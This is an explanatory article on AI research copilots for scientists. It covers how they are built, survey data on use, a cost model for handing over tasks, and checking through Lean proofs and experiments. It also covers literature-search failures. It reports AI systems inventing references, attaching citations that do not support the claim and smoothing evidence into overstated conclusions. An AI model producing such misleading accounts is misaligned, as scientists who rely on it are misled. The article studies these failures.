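# AI research copilots for scientists: what they can safely automate and where people must still check

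## What research copilots are and how scientists use them

A research copilot is an AI system that carries out parts of a scientist's work on request, while the scientist stays responsible for the result. Copilots search the literature, draft lab protocols, write and run analysis code, answer questions at the bench and, in some labs, send instructions to instruments. They grew out of general chat assistants such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, which many scientists still use directly. The term is informal, and vendors also use "co-scientist" or "workbench" to mean much the same thing.

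A copilot's usefulness depends on how often it errs and whether anyone notices, and both vary greatly with the task. A wrong reference in a draft takes a few minutes to find, while a wrong volume in a pipetting script can ruin a week's samples before anyone suspects it. The way a copilot is built explains much of this variation.

### The parts of a copilot

A research copilot is built around a language model, an AI model trained to predict text. The model continues the text it is given, one small piece at a time, which lets it answer questions, write code and follow instructions. Without further help, it doesn't look anything up, so its answer about a paper comes from patterns in its training text. The same question can also produce different answers on different runs.

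Retrieval gives the model information it lacks. Search software finds relevant documents, such as papers, database entries or the laboratory's own protocols, and copies passages from them into the model's prompt.

Tools are programs that the model can call. The model writes a request in a fixed format, and ordinary software runs it and returns the result as text. Typical tools run Python code, query a gene database or open an electronic lab notebook, where many laboratories keep their records. An agent is a language model that is given a goal and a set of tools, and that plans and takes several steps by itself. Buntz (2026), in *For AI co-scientists to scale, scientists have to trust them*, credits the Model Context Protocol with much of the move from chat boxes to agents in laboratory software. The protocol is an open standard from the AI company Anthropic for connecting AI assistants to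 other programs.

The last part is a set of plain-text instructions that adapt the system to one laboratory. They might specify which statistical test the group uses or how it names its samples. Claude Science, a copilot that Anthropic released in beta in June 2026, combines all these parts. According to Anthropic's *Claude Science, an AI workbench for scientists, is now available* (2026), the user talks to a coordinating agent that can start other agents and has more than 60 ready-made connectors and "skills" (packaged instructions for a type of task). A laboratory can save its own analysis pipeline as a skill, which is then available in later sessions. A separate reviewer agent checks citations and calculations.

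### One request, from question to output

Suppose a biologist has measured gene activity in cells from glioma, a type of brain tumour, with and without a drug. She asks her copilot which genes changed and whether anyone has linked them to drug resistance.

The agent first turns the question into a plan, and the first error can occur at this step. "Changed" has no single meaning in statistics, so somebody has to choose a test and a threshold. The agent can follow the laboratory's written instructions if they specify these. Otherwise, the model will make some common choice, which may not appear in its output. But if the instructions are saved as a skill, an outdated threshold will recur in every analysis until someone edits the file.

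Next the agent fetches the data. According to Buntz, Sapio Sciences, which makes lab notebook software, limits the language model to writing the query, and the database supplies the answer. To combine two sets of records, the agent writes Python code instead of having the model reason over the rows. This makes invented data much less likely, but it doesn't prevent a query for the wrong data. A search that leaves out one batch of samples will return the same incomplete table every time, and that consistency makes the table look trustworthy. Sapio shows the search it ran beside the results, which helps if the scientist reads it.

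An error in statistical code does more harm when the code still runs, because the error is harder to notice than a crash. If the code swaps the "treated" and "untreated" labels, for example, every gene whose expression rose will appear to have fallen, and the plot will still look normal.

The agent searches the literature to answer the second half of the question. Many genes have several names, and a search under one will miss papers that use another. Jérôme Lecoq, a neuroscientist at the Allen Institute in Seattle who had early access to Claude Science, told Mackenzie in *Early Verdicts on Claude Science* that the system could not read papers behind paywalls. He could get it to weigh the quality of individual papers only to some extent. The biologist's answer may therefore rest on papers that were free to read, with weak and strong studies given equal weight.

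Finally, the model writes the summary. It can attach a claim to a paper that does not support it, state a tentative finding as a firm one, or cite a paper that does not exist. According to Anthropic, the reviewer agent in Claude Science checks for incorrect citations, numbers with no traceable origin, and figures that do not match their code. But a reviewer that works from the output is unlikely to notice that the search missed a paper, or that a threshold is reasonable in general but wrong for this experiment. Lecoq's team still found occasional mistakes in literature reviews that reviewer agents had checked, though Mackenzie gives no rate.

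The summary then reaches the biologist, who may accept it too easily, a tendency that psychologists call automation bias.

### Hallucination, verification and validation

A hallucination is plausible output that is made up, typically a reference to a nonexistent paper. People often use the word for any AI mistake, but most of the errors in the glioma example were mislabelled real data and missing papers. The distinction matters in practice because looking up an invented reference exposes it within a minute, while only someone who knows the field or repeats the search another way will notice a missing one. Both problems came up when Ai2, a non-profit AI research institute, interviewed 17 scientists for *Where scientists draw the line on AI agents* in November 2026. Several described checking AI answers against the original publications. They worried about subtle inaccuracies in confidently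 worded answers and about tools that retrieve only the studies favouring a preferred hypothesis.

Checking takes two forms. Verification means comparing an output with its source, its specification or a known answer. Validation means testing by experiment or observation whether a claim is true. Suppose a copilot reports that silencing a certain gene makes glioma cells more sensitive to a drug, and cites a paper. To verify this, a biologist confirms that the paper exists and reports that effect for that gene in that kind of cell. To validate it, she silences the gene in her own cells, adds the drug and counts the cells that survive. The claim can pass verification but fail validation because the paper was wrong or its cells behaved differently from hers. A true claim can also fail verification because the copilot invented the reference.

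Fields differ in how much they can settle by verification alone. In *Why AI is speeding up scientific research but not lab experiments*, Hall contrasts a mathematical proof, which one can settle by checking it against formal rules, with a predicted protein function, which someone has to test in a living system because verification alone settles very little.

### Four kinds of product

Chat assistants such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini are the simplest and most familiar kind of research copilot. They can search or run code within a conversation, but the scientist usually directs each step and sees each answer before asking for the next.

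A deep research tool is an agent that searches many sources and returns a long report with citations. Google and OpenAI both offer one, called Deep Research, in their chat assistants. Lecoq built a larger system of this kind in Claude Science. Its agents read thousands of papers, store the central claim and main number from each in a database, and write a review section by section. Anthropic reports that his team once needed up to two years to write such a review and has now produced about ten, many of them over 100 pages, which is a lot for someone to check.

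Data-analysis agents write code, run it and interpret the results. This group includes general coding agents such as OpenAI's Codex and Anthropic's Claude Code, and Claude Science also fits mainly in it. Sapio's agent, Elain, works from the lab notebook. Stephen Francis, who studies glioma genetics at the University of California, San Francisco, told Anthropic that Claude Science cut one kind of analysis to roughly a tenth of the usual time, and his group confirmed the results independently. Anthropic chose which users to quote, so his account is evidence of what the product can do for skilled users, but weak evidence of what it does in a typical laboratory.

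Other systems connect to lab equipment. Ginkgo Bioworks, a biotechnology company, opened its Cloud Lab in March 2026. A scientist submits a protocol in plain language, and an agent named EstiMate returns a price for running it on Ginkgo's automated equipment. The start-up Potato uses a language model to propose ideas and interpret papers, but it uses conventional software that gives the same result every time for volumes, liquid transfers and the layout of the robot's deck. Its chief technology officer, Ryan Kosai, told Buntz that being only 95% correct about volumes can invalidate a whole experiment.

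Many products fit into more than one of these groups. Some, such as Google's Co-Scientist, a set of agents that propose and rank hypotheses, fit none of them well.

### How much scientists use them, and for what

In September 2026, Codreanu, Imas and colleagues at Google, Google DeepMind and the research group MIT FutureTech published *AI in Science*, a broad study of AI use in science. The study combines about 15 million interactions with Gemini, an inventory of more than 2,600 specialised scientific models, and a survey of 637 active scientists in the United States and the United Kingdom.

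Of those scientists, 46.6% used AI intensively (every day), 30.6% frequently, 15.5% sometimes, and 7.2% rarely or never. About 44% said their main bottleneck had moved over the past two years towards later stages, such as physical experiments and data collection, and 41% said their backlog of untested hypotheses had grown.

The headline saving of nearly seven hours a week is an average among only those researchers who reported a net saving (Ramel, 2026, *AI's Productivity Gains in Science Tempered by Time Spent Validating Outputs*). About three quarters of the sample reported saving time, according to DeepTech's *MIT、谷歌发布重磅报告* (2026), a Chinese account of the study. If the remaining quarter saved nothing, the average across the whole sample would be closer to five hours.

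Mihai Codreanu, a lead researcher on the study, told Hall that 89% of those who save time spend more than a tenth of the saving on checking AI output, and 46% spend more than a quarter. For someone who saves seven hours a week, a quarter is an hour and three quarters. These figures mix two kinds of work. Codreanu explained in an interview for *The Next Bottleneck in AI for Science* (Gamble, 2026) that "verifying" can mean reviewing code or a proof in computer science and mathematics, but testing in a laboratory in the life sciences. Some respondents may therefore have counted an afternoon of looking up references, and others an experiment they would have run anyway.

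The researchers recruited the 637 respondents through online panels, whose members have signed up to answer surveys. Hall points out that this may overrepresent frequent AI users. The 46.6% figure is therefore more likely to be too high than too low for scientists in general, and the shift in bottlenecks may also be overstated if heavy users feel it most. The survey is better evidence that the pattern exists, and that checking takes up a noticeable part of the gains, than of how common either is.

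In a drug-industry poll at its European conference in London in April, the Pistoia Alliance (2026), a non-profit that promotes collaboration in life-sciences research, asked where AI was bringing benefits. Of the respondents, 54% named teams that prepare regulatory submissions and reports, 21% named research analysis teams, and 13% named the automation of scientific workflows and experiments. Only 1% saw value in the wet lab, where people handle liquids, cells and tissues.

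That 1% has been repeated more widely than it should be. The Alliance counted 300 attendees but did not publish how many answered, so the figure represents about three people at most. Buntz reports a further 9% for decision support, which brings the total to 98% and suggests that each person could choose only one answer. If so, 1% put the wet lab first, and the other 99% may still have seen some value there. The respondents were industry leaders rather than a sample of bench scientists, and 69% reported that their organisations lacked clear metrics for AI's effect on the cost or time of drug research. The poll records where managers in one industry think the benefit is greatest, but it doesn't measure how often bench scientists use a copilot. In November 2025, a survey of 150 bench scientists by Sapio, which sells a product to this group, found that 45% were using public AI tools through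 personal accounts.

Usage records, which don't depend on anyone's memory, support the broad contrast between desk and bench. Anthropic's *How scientists use Claude* (2026) analysed about 207,000 research sessions. Data analysis made up 33.7% of those in Claude and 48.1% of those in Claude Code, according to the Korean summary *Anthropic, 과학 연구 세션 20만건 분석 보고서* (2026). The study also scored tasks by how well AI could in theory perform them, and the lowest fifth, which contained most of the physical tasks, saw hardly any use. Other companies' records differ on which desk tasks are most common. *LLMs and the Organization of Scientific Work* (2026) cites 42% for data analysis and modelling in Gemini, whereas in ChatGPT reading and acquiring knowledge accounted for more than 35% of research requests in June and July 2026 and writing for more than 30%. Some of that difference may arise because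 each company sorts requests into its own categories.

Chat records also show some of the checking scientists do. Liao, Shan and Chatterji (2026), in *Science at the Frontier*, studied over half a million messages from 1,819 academic scientists on a ChatGPT plan for researchers. On average, the scientists followed up on about a third of their requests, asking for clarification, checking or revision. Within the same task, they followed up more often when the request called for greater expertise. The records don't capture checks made outside the chat, such as opening a cited paper or rerunning the numbers in other software, so the scientists did not necessarily accept the other two thirds unchecked.

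## Deciding which tasks to hand over

The burden of using a copilot includes the time a scientist spends checking its work, inside or outside the chat, and the damage from errors she misses. Handing over a task makes sense if the total burden is smaller than that of doing the work by hand, where people also make mistakes.

One can estimate both costs in hours:

Cost with AI = t + c + p·d·r + p·(1 − d)·L

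Cost by hand = T + q·L

With AI, a task takes t hours to set up, including writing the request and gathering the files, and c hours to check. The output has a probability p of containing a consequential error, meaning one that would change a result or spoil material. The check catches a share d of these errors, and each one caught takes r hours to repair. Each missed error results in a loss of L hours. By hand, the task takes T hours, and the probability that an error remains at the end is q.

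The results are averages over many tasks of the same kind. Most file conversions go well and a few go badly, and the formula averages the losses from the bad ones over all conversions.

### Two invented cases

Both cases below and their numbers are fictitious. In one, a scientist needs a script to convert a folder of instrument files into another format. In the other, she needs a protocol for tissue samples that she cannot replace. The last column adds a pilot run, which is a trial of the protocol on expendable material. The pilot takes two hours and cuts missed errors to a sixth, whoever wrote the protocol.

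| | Conversion script | Protocol | Protocol with pilot run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Set-up time, t | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Checking time, c | 0.25 | 1 | 1 + 2 |
| Chance of an error, p | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Share caught, d | 0.95 | 0.7 | 0.95 |
| Repair time, r | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Loss from a missed error, L | 5 | 200 | 200 |
| Time by hand, T | 3 | 3 | 3 + 2 |
| Chance of an error by hand, q | 0.01 | 0.02 | 0.0033 |
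| **Cost with AI (hours)** | **0.57** | **7.29** | **4.30** |
| **Cost by hand (hours)** | **3.05** | **7.00** | **5.67** |

Handing over the script is an easy decision. Requesting and checking it takes half an hour, while writing it by hand takes three hours, and errors add only about four minutes on average. If the check caught nothing, the total time with AI would still be only one hour, so the guesses could be badly wrong without changing the decision. Google DeepMind's *Conjecture Machines* (2026) gives a similar script, one that cleans and merges three datasets, as an example of work that agents now do in minutes.

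The choice is much closer for the protocol. The copilot saves an hour and three quarters of work, but errors that slip through waste an average of six hours per protocol, compared with four when it is written by hand. Overall, writing it by hand takes 17 minutes less, a difference far smaller than the uncertainty in any of the guesses. If the check caught 72% of errors instead of 70%, using the copilot would take less time.

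With a pilot run, using the copilot to write the protocol saves more than an hour over writing it by hand. But the pilot matters more than who writes the protocol, since either version with a pilot takes less time than either version without one. Comparing a piloted AI draft with an unpiloted handwritten one would wrongly credit the copilot with time saved by the pilot.

As L grows, the time saved matters less, and the choice depends more on which route leaves fewer errors. For the protocol without a pilot, the copilot route leaves an error with probability p·(1 − d), or 3%, compared with a q of 2% by hand. Working by hand therefore takes fewer hours on average whenever a missed error would lose more than about 170 hours. With the pilot, that threshold is roughly 1,020 hours. For the script, the copilot route leaves fewer errors than the scientist would, so it is the better choice however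 large the loss.

The formula treats a 3% chance of losing 200 hours as equal to a certain loss of six hours. A group with only one set of samples may reasonably prefer the certain loss.

### The inputs that are hardest to know

A scientist can time t, c, r and T, and can usually make a rough guess at L. The error rates p and q are harder to measure because someone has to know the right answers, and p changes with the model and the type of request.

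The hardest input to estimate is d, because a missed error leaves no record. Someone who finds three errors in fifty outputs can't tell whether there were three or ten. One way to estimate d is to plant known errors and count how many the checker catches. The pilot run has the same problem, because "a sixth" is a guess about how many errors will show up on spare material, and an error that affects only the real samples won't show up there.

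Huang, Xiao and Vishnoi (2026), in *Delegation and Verification under AI*, built a mathematical model with nearly the same parts, except that a worker who finds an error redoes the whole task. To show how the model's parameters could be estimated, they used records of clinicians reading chest X-rays with and without AI. Working alone, one clinician matched the expert diagnosis on all 14 conditions in 44.7% of 38 cases. The AI alone did so in 36.8%, and the clinician with the AI in 39.5%, taking about a third less time than when working alone. Given these figures, the model implies that this clinician caught 9.3% of the AI's errors.

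But those percentages correspond to 17, 14 and 15 cases, so the estimate of d is based on a difference of one case, and one more correct diagnosis would have doubled it. This dataset also had a reference diagnosis for every patient, and few laboratories have comparable reference answers for their own work.

In the model, a worker's best choice tends to jump between doing everything by hand, delegating with checks and delegating without them, sometimes after only a small change in checking skill. The worker also weighs only her own losses. A student who saves an afternoon by skipping a check may not bear the loss of the ruined samples, so L should be the loss to the whole group. Because workers ignore losses to others, better AI can lower the quality of work in the model, as people who check poorly delegate more. This result is theoretical, but it can occur even when everyone responds sensibly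 to their own incentives, without carelessness or bias.

### Questions to ask of any task

Few people will know p and d precisely for a given task, but five questions about the task give a rough idea of the answer.

If someone can check the output exactly, by comparing it with a definite right answer such as the number of rows in the original file, d moves towards 1. Fung (2026), in *A Reproducible Demonstration of AI-Assisted Scientific Workflow on Canonical Benchmarks*, had an unnamed generative AI system write code for physics problems with known solutions. One was the quantum harmonic oscillator, whose energy levels are exactly ½, 1½, 2½ and so on. The largest error in the first six levels was 0.00034, and halving the grid spacing cut the errors to about a quarter, as theory predicts. A mistake in the code would have shown up immediately. Real research problems have no known answers to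 compare against, but a scientist can run the same code on a solved problem first.

A copilot saves little time if its work takes about as long to check as to do, as when the only way to check a summary of forty papers is to read all forty. Very small tasks may not be worth handing over either, because instructing the copilot and checking its output can take longer than doing the task, even if the copilot makes no errors. *Intelligent AI Delegation* (Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero, 2026) proposes splitting a task that is too laborious or subjective to check until each part can be checked separately. The proposal is meant for networks of AI agents, but it is sensible for scientists too. A scientist could ask for a table that pairs every claim with the sentence supporting it, check that, and only then ask for the summary.

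Handing over a task is riskier when an error wouldn't show, like the swapped labels in the glioma example. Long outputs can also hide errors. Vivek Natarajan, who co-leads work on Co-Scientist, told Google DeepMind that a single made-up claim on page 10 can invalidate the whole document. What the checker sees matters too. *Autonomous Research Agents* (Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment in which people gave feedback to a coding agent after seeing only what its programs produced. None of the tasks fully succeeded until the feedback also drew on the code.

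The decision to hand over a task should depend partly on whether someone can undo it. Someone can undo a file conversion if the originals remain, but refreezing a thawed tissue sample doesn't restore it. Many tasks become irreversible at one identifiable moment, such as when a robot starts to pipette or someone deletes the raw data, and the best time for a check is just before that moment.

The value of d depends as much on the checker's skill as on the method. This is a problem because copilots are most attractive for work that people can't do themselves. A biologist who can't program gains the most from a copilot that can, since her T is very large, but she is also the least likely to spot a mistake in the code. Her d may be close to zero unless she has a test that doesn't require reading the code, or a colleague who can read it.

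### Mathematical proof: when a machine can check

Mathematics has the best exact check of any field. Hales (2026) explains in *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover* that software checks every step of a formal proof, down to the foundations of mathematics and the rules of logic. Most mathematicians use Lean for this, along with Mathlib, its shared library of definitions and theorems. Writing formal proofs used to be extremely slow. The formal proof of the Kepler conjecture, about the densest way to stack spheres, took people about 20 work-years. In September 2026, Anthropic announced that AI had generated a 13-million-line formal proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in 11 days.

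On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture connected with the distribution of prime numbers, as 17 million lines of Lean. Nobody has to read those lines to trust them. The checks took about a day, according to the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). Dozens of people compiled the code, and several independent checkers accepted the proof. Two other tools confirmed that the theorem it proved was exactly the one in Mathlib, and experts had already vetted the wording of that theorem.

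A person has to confirm that a formal statement means what the mathematician intended, because Lean checks only that the proof establishes the statement. Xena's blog post *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026) gives a simple example. Fermat's Last Theorem concerns positive whole numbers, but Lean's natural numbers include zero. A version stated for natural numbers is therefore false, since 0³ + 0³ = 0³, but Lean still accepts it as a well-formed statement.

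A formal statement that is too easy to prove is more dangerous than a false one, which would be noticed because nobody could prove it. *The Faithfulness Gap* (2026) uses the textbook theorem that a continuous function on a suitable set reaches a maximum, meaning there is one point x where the function is at least as high as at every point y. Swapping the order gives "for every y there is an x where the function is at least as high as at y", which is trivially true because x can be y. Lean would accept the proof, and the file could still carry the original theorem's name.

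In October 2026 OpenAI published 722 mathematics papers, many with Lean code. Xena reports that for about 38 of the 290 theorems with code, the code does not state the paper's main theorem. OpenAI never claimed that it did, but a reader who saw only that a paper came with Lean code could easily assume so. *What Has Actually Been Proved?* (2026) points out that code can also compile while its main theorem depends on an unfinished proof, which Lean marks with the placeholder "sorry".

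People also make mistakes when they check formal statements. Browning, Ledvinka and colleagues (2026), in *A dataset of formalised theorem statements from the Annals of Mathematics*, spent ten months writing 50 statements by hand and reviewed each one in depth. They then had Claude Fable 5 and GPT 5.6 Sol Ultra look for errors, and the models found mistakes in 11 of the 50. In another seven, the models found that the published theorem lacked an assumption, usually a trivial one. The mathematicians reviewed these findings and made the corrections. The study did not test the newer versions of either model.

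The proof checker can also have bugs. AI agents found some in Lean's own checker in 2026. In response, Lean now comes with four additional checkers, so a bug in one is unlikely to let a false proof through all of them (de Moura, 2026, *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels*).

Ordinary research code is similar, with weaker guarantees. Software can run a hundred tests in a second, but a person still has to decide whether they test the right thing.

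### Protein function: when checking means an experiment

No equivalent of Lean exists for checking a prediction of what a protein does. *Limitations of current machine learning models in predicting enzymatic functions* (de Crécy-Lagard, Dias and colleagues, 2025) examined 453 predictions for poorly understood proteins in the bacterium *E. coli*. DeepECTransformer, a specialised model that assigns enzymes to standard categories, made the predictions. The study compared each one with the literature and databases and found that 245 (54%) conflicted with the evidence, 166 were correct and 42 remained uncertain. Of the correct predictions, 136 were already in the main protein database and 27 were vaguer than its existing entries, which left three that added new information.

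Some of the errors would be obvious to a specialist. For example, the model labelled one protein as an enzyme that makes mycothiol, a substance that *E. coli* does not produce. Someone from another field might miss the error and order reagents for an experiment based on it.

Even a laboratory test was not always conclusive. The model's developers had tested three of the proteins in test tubes, and all three showed the predicted activity. De Crécy-Lagard and colleagues accepted one of these predictions, left one undecided and rejected the third, for the protein YciO. YciO's activity was more than 10,000 times weaker than that of the enzyme known to perform the function, and experiments in living cells showed that YciO does not perform it.

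These figures come from one older model tested on deliberately difficult proteins, so they are weak evidence of current systems' error rates. Checking is still difficult, though. *RumiFold* (2026), which presents a language model trained to work with proteins, includes examples where the model gets the kind of protein and its role right but one detail wrong, such as the molecule it acts on. Such an answer reads well and may help scientists decide which protein to test first. They still have to run the test, so the copilot saves them time on choosing proteins but almost none on validation.

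### A first sorting of research tasks

Ding and colleagues rank checks by how strongly a pass implies that the claim is true and how hard it is for a false claim to pass. Proof checkers come first, followed by software tests, then experiments and simulations, then comparison with cited sources. Expert judgement is sixth of eight, and the model's opinion of its own work is last. The ranking helps a scientist judge how far to trust a check, but not which check her claim needs. For a claim about a living cell, a software test can't replace an experiment, even though it ranks higher.

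The table below applies the first four questions to the main tasks in a research project. It has no column for skill, which depends on who is checking. The entries are initial estimates to compare with the evidence on each task.

| Task | Exact check? | Cheaper to check than do? | Would an error show? | Can one undo it? | First estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Finding papers | For papers found, not papers missed | Yes | Invented papers would, missing ones would not | Yes | Hand over, then search another way |
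| Extracting data from papers | Yes, against the paper | Usually | Rarely | Until someone uses the data | Hand over, check against the source |
| Choosing a hypothesis | No | No, it takes an experiment | Only after the experiment | No, the time is gone | Ask for suggestions, let a person choose |
| Drafting a protocol | Partly, such as volumes | Usually | Often only in the results | Until bench work starts | Hand over the draft, then pilot it |
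| Advice at the bench | Rarely | Often no time to check | Sometimes | Often not | Let a person decide |
| Running a robot | Partly, in a dry run | Yes | Sometimes | Not once samples are loaded | Hand over after a dry run |
| Converting files | Yes | Yes | Yes, with counts and spot checks | Yes, if the originals remain | Hand over |
| Writing analysis code | Partly, on data with a known answer | Usually | Crashes would, wrong statistics might not | Until publication | Hand over with tests |
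| Drafting the paper | Partly, such as numbers and citations | Usually | Overstated claims rarely would | Until publication | Hand over the draft, check each claim |

A better model lowers p in every row, but scientists still can't see which papers it missed or replace a thawed sample. A task can also move up the table if someone finds an easier way to check it, such as the dry run for robots.

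## Searching and summarising the literature

Anyone can look up whether a reference exists, but a literature summary can have other errors. It can miss important papers, give the wrong details for a real paper, cite a paper that doesn't support the sentence, or draw a firmer conclusion than the evidence allows. These errors enter at different stages of the work.

### How a deep research tool builds a report

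Suppose the biologist with the glioma cells picks one gene from her results and asks a deep research tool whether it affects resistance to the drug. The tool first turns her question into search queries. If the queries miss papers, such as those that use only an older name for the gene, later steps are unlikely to find them.

A search engine then returns a ranked list, usually with short extracts, and the agent picks from it. This selection may favour well-known work. *LLM hallucinations in the wild* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) examined papers with apparently invented references, a sign that a language model had helped compile the list. The real references in those papers leaned towards more productive and more cited authors than the references in comparable papers. This suggests, though indirectly, that the agent is more likely to miss a small study from an unknown group. It also cannot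 find unpublished results, which are often negative.

Next, the agent takes notes on what it found. Many systems divide this work among several agents, which pass summaries to one another. *Who is the Agent to Blame?* (Hirsch, Wan and colleagues, 2026) traced errors through three open-source systems by comparing each agent's sentences with the material it had received. Agents that extracted or summarised text from one document at a time made mistakes in 1% to 15% of the sampled output. In Nvidia's AI-Q, the agent that summarised all the results of a search together made mistakes in 62% of its sentences, and the agent that turned those summaries into research notes did so in 71%. Missing or incomplete citations also counted as mistakes, so these are not rates of false statements. AI-Q used a small model for the note-taking, so a stronger one might do better.

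Finally, a coordinating agent combines the notes into a report with citations. About 85% of the errors in AI-Q's final reports began at this step. About 31% of the coordinating agent's errors were invented content, and the rest were citation mistakes. By this point the agent may be working from a summary of a summary. When Hirsch and colleagues replaced the notes with passages copied from the sources and told the coordinating agent not to use uncited material, the share of claims supported by their citations rose by about five percentage points.

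### Papers that do not exist

When a language model writes a reference from patterns in its training text, the authors, title, journal and page range will fit together even if the paper doesn't exist. The risk of a made-up reference is greatest when the model has no search tool, or when someone gives it a job that a database should do. *谁的锅？* (李 and 梅, 2026) describes two scientists who, while writing a commentary for the journal *PNAS*, had Microsoft Copilot turn a list of PubMed IDs, the numbers that identify papers in a large biomedical database, into formatted references. Ordinary reference software does this by looking up each number. The scientists didn't check Copilot's output, and most of the references could not be found in any public database. *PNAS* retracted the commentary in July 2026, nine months after publishing it, because of the references and an AI-generated figure.

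Zhao and colleagues tried to count invented references across science. They checked 111 million references in 2.5 million papers. The papers came from the preprint servers arXiv, bioRxiv and SSRN, where authors post papers before journals review them, and from PubMed Central, an archive of published biomedical articles. Software compared the title of each reference with two large databases of papers and found a match for 95%. A language model then removed references to things other than academic papers and cleaned up titles the software had misread, which left 1.5% unmatched. The researchers searched for those on Google Scholar.

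A title that still has no match isn't necessarily invented. Some real papers are missing from every database, and this was true before ChatGPT. The unmatched share stayed fairly stable until late 2022, so the researchers treated it as the normal error rate and attributed only the excess to AI. In simplified form:

Invented references = N·(u − b)

Here N is the number of references in a given month, u is the share of those references that are unmatched, and b is the unmatched share expected from the earlier years. By August 2025 the excess, u − b, was 0.21% in bioRxiv, 0.27% in PubMed Central, 0.39% in arXiv and 1.91% in SSRN. Summing the monthly estimates over 2025 gives 146,932 nonexistent references. The data end in August, so this total assumes that the trend continued through December.

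This method can't identify which references are invented, and it would also count references whose titles became harder to match after 2022 for other reasons. AI is still the most likely main cause, because papers whose wording showed stronger signs of AI writing had more unmatched references, as did fields where such writing was more common.

The size of the problem is much less certain than the figure of 146,932 suggests. *The Lancet* published another audit in May 2026, which its lead researcher, Maxim Topaz of Columbia University, discussed in an interview with 林 (2026), in *AI催生生物医学科研危机？*. His team screened about 2.5 million papers in PubMed Central and found 56.9 invented references per 10,000 papers in early 2026, up from about 4 in 2023. Zhao and colleagues also found a steep rise, but their estimate is more than twenty times higher. The PubMed Central papers they sampled had about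 51 references each, so their excess of 0.27% equals nearly 1,400 per 10,000 papers. The methods probably explain much of the gap. Topaz's team counted only references that its software flagged as fabricated and human reviewers validated, which would leave out doubtful cases, while Zhao and colleagues counted every unmatched title above the baseline.

Existing safeguards stop few of these references. Zhao and colleagues estimate that 78.8% of the nonexistent references in arXiv submissions passed moderation, which isn't designed to check reference lists. They also checked the published versions of 2,241 bioRxiv preprints that had unmatched references, and found that 85.3% of the invented references remained. That figure excludes preprints that journals rejected, so it describes how well journals correct the papers they accept.

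AI conferences have the same problem, even though many of their authors and reviewers study language models. For *GPTZero finds 100 new hallucinations in NeurIPS 2025 accepted papers*, Shmatko, Adam and colleagues scanned 4,841 papers from a leading AI conference with software from GPTZero, a company that sells AI detection tools. *Compound Deception in Elite Peer Review* (Ansari, 2026) reports that the 100 invented references they confirmed were in 53 papers, or about 1% of the total. Three to five experts had reviewed each paper. *Phantom References* (Russinovich, Siva Kumar and Salem, 2026) found at least two likely invented references in roughly one in twenty papers from the same conference. Its count included references to real papers with substantially wrong author lists, which may explain part of the difference.

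The Association for Computational Linguistics (ACL) found citations to nonexistent literature in over 100 papers it had already accepted for its 2026 conference. Software flagged the suspect references, experts confirmed that the cited works did not exist, and the organisers rejected the papers.

Most papers with invented references contain only one or two among many real ones, so spot checks usually miss them. If one reference in a list of fifty is invented, someone who looks up five at random has a 10% chance of finding it.

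### Real papers with wrong details

Of the 100 NeurIPS references, Ansari classed 66 as entirely made up and 27 as mixing real and false details, such as real co-authors with a title they never wrote. The most deceptive kind had a working identifier that led to a different paper. This was the main fault in four references and an additional fault in 29. Because the link opens a real paper, it may reassure readers who don't compare the titles. Nature (2026) describes a citation with a title much like that of a preprint by the researcher Guillaume Cabanac. The citation listed *Nature* as the journal, though he had never formally published the preprint, and its identifier did not lead to his work.

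Web search reduces citation errors but does not eliminate them. In *BibTeX Citation Hallucinations in Scientific Publishing Agents*, Rao and Callison-Burch (2026) gave three models with web search (GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash) the title and author of 931 real papers and asked for the full references. The models got 83.6% of the details right, but only 50.9% of the references were entirely correct. Accuracy was 27.7 percentage points lower for recent papers than for highly cited ones, which suggests that the models still relied on patterns from their training text. The study did not test newer versions of the three models, which have since come out.

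The researchers then fetched each paper's record from bibliographic databases and had the models correct their references against it. This raised the share of fully correct references to 78.3%. A wrong page number does little harm, but a wrong identifier can send a reader, or another AI agent, to the wrong paper.

### Citations that do not support the sentence

A reference can be accurate and still not support the sentence it follows. In *Cited but Not Verified*, Onweller, Lumer and colleagues (2026) tested this with 14 models working as deep research agents. Software fetched every cited page and checked whether the link worked, whether the page was about the right topic, and whether it supported the facts in the sentences that cited it.

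Links worked more than 94% of the time for 12 of the 14 models. Among the 11 closed models, whose developers don't release the weights, 81% to 96% of the cited pages were on topic. But the pages supported the facts they were cited for only 39% of the time for GPT-5 Mini, the weakest of these models, and 77% for Claude Opus 4.5, the strongest. A scientist who clicks a few links and finds sensible papers has therefore learned little about whether the sentences citing them are right.

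The support figures are probably too low. An AI judge made the decisions, and in the topic test it was given only the first 5,000 characters of each page, or about 800 words. The paper states this limit only for the topic test, but if the fact check used the same shortened text, a result reported on page six would have counted as unsupported. The software also treated a citation at the end of a passage as covering all the uncited sentences before it, so an agent's own remark in the middle could count as a failure. Each citation was judged separately, so a sentence that needed support from two papers could fail twice.

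The sample may also be smaller than the 130 questions the paper lists, because success rates such as 83.3% and 96.7% fit 30 questions per model much better. The researchers reviewed only 50 to 100 of the judge's decisions by hand. The study is good evidence that many sentences with working links are not supported by the linked sources, but the exact rates are uncertain and newer models may do better.

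Onweller and colleagues also varied how many searches and other tool calls two of the models could make. With at most two calls, the cited pages supported 79% of GPT-5.4's claims and 80% of Claude Opus 4.6's. With up to 150 calls, the figures fell to 17% and 58%. An agent with more sources has more chances to attach a fact to the wrong one. Longer reports with more uncited sentences could also explain some of the drop, because of how the software assigned citations. Either way, several narrow questions may give more reliable citations than one broad request.

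### Claim smoothing

Carefully checking every citation will still miss some errors. Suppose that in two studies, each using one laboratory cell line, silencing the biologist's gene made glioma cells more sensitive to the drug. In a third, it had no effect on cells taken from patients. A report might state that silencing the gene overcomes drug resistance in glioma and cite the first two studies. Both are real and offer some support for the claim, but it is too broad.

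Singha Roy, Wadhwa and Durrett (2026) call this smoothing in *Quantifying Claim Smoothing by LLM Research Agents*. They define a smoothed claim as a conclusion that draws on several pieces of evidence, some of which support at least part of it, but that as a whole is stronger or broader than the evidence warrants.

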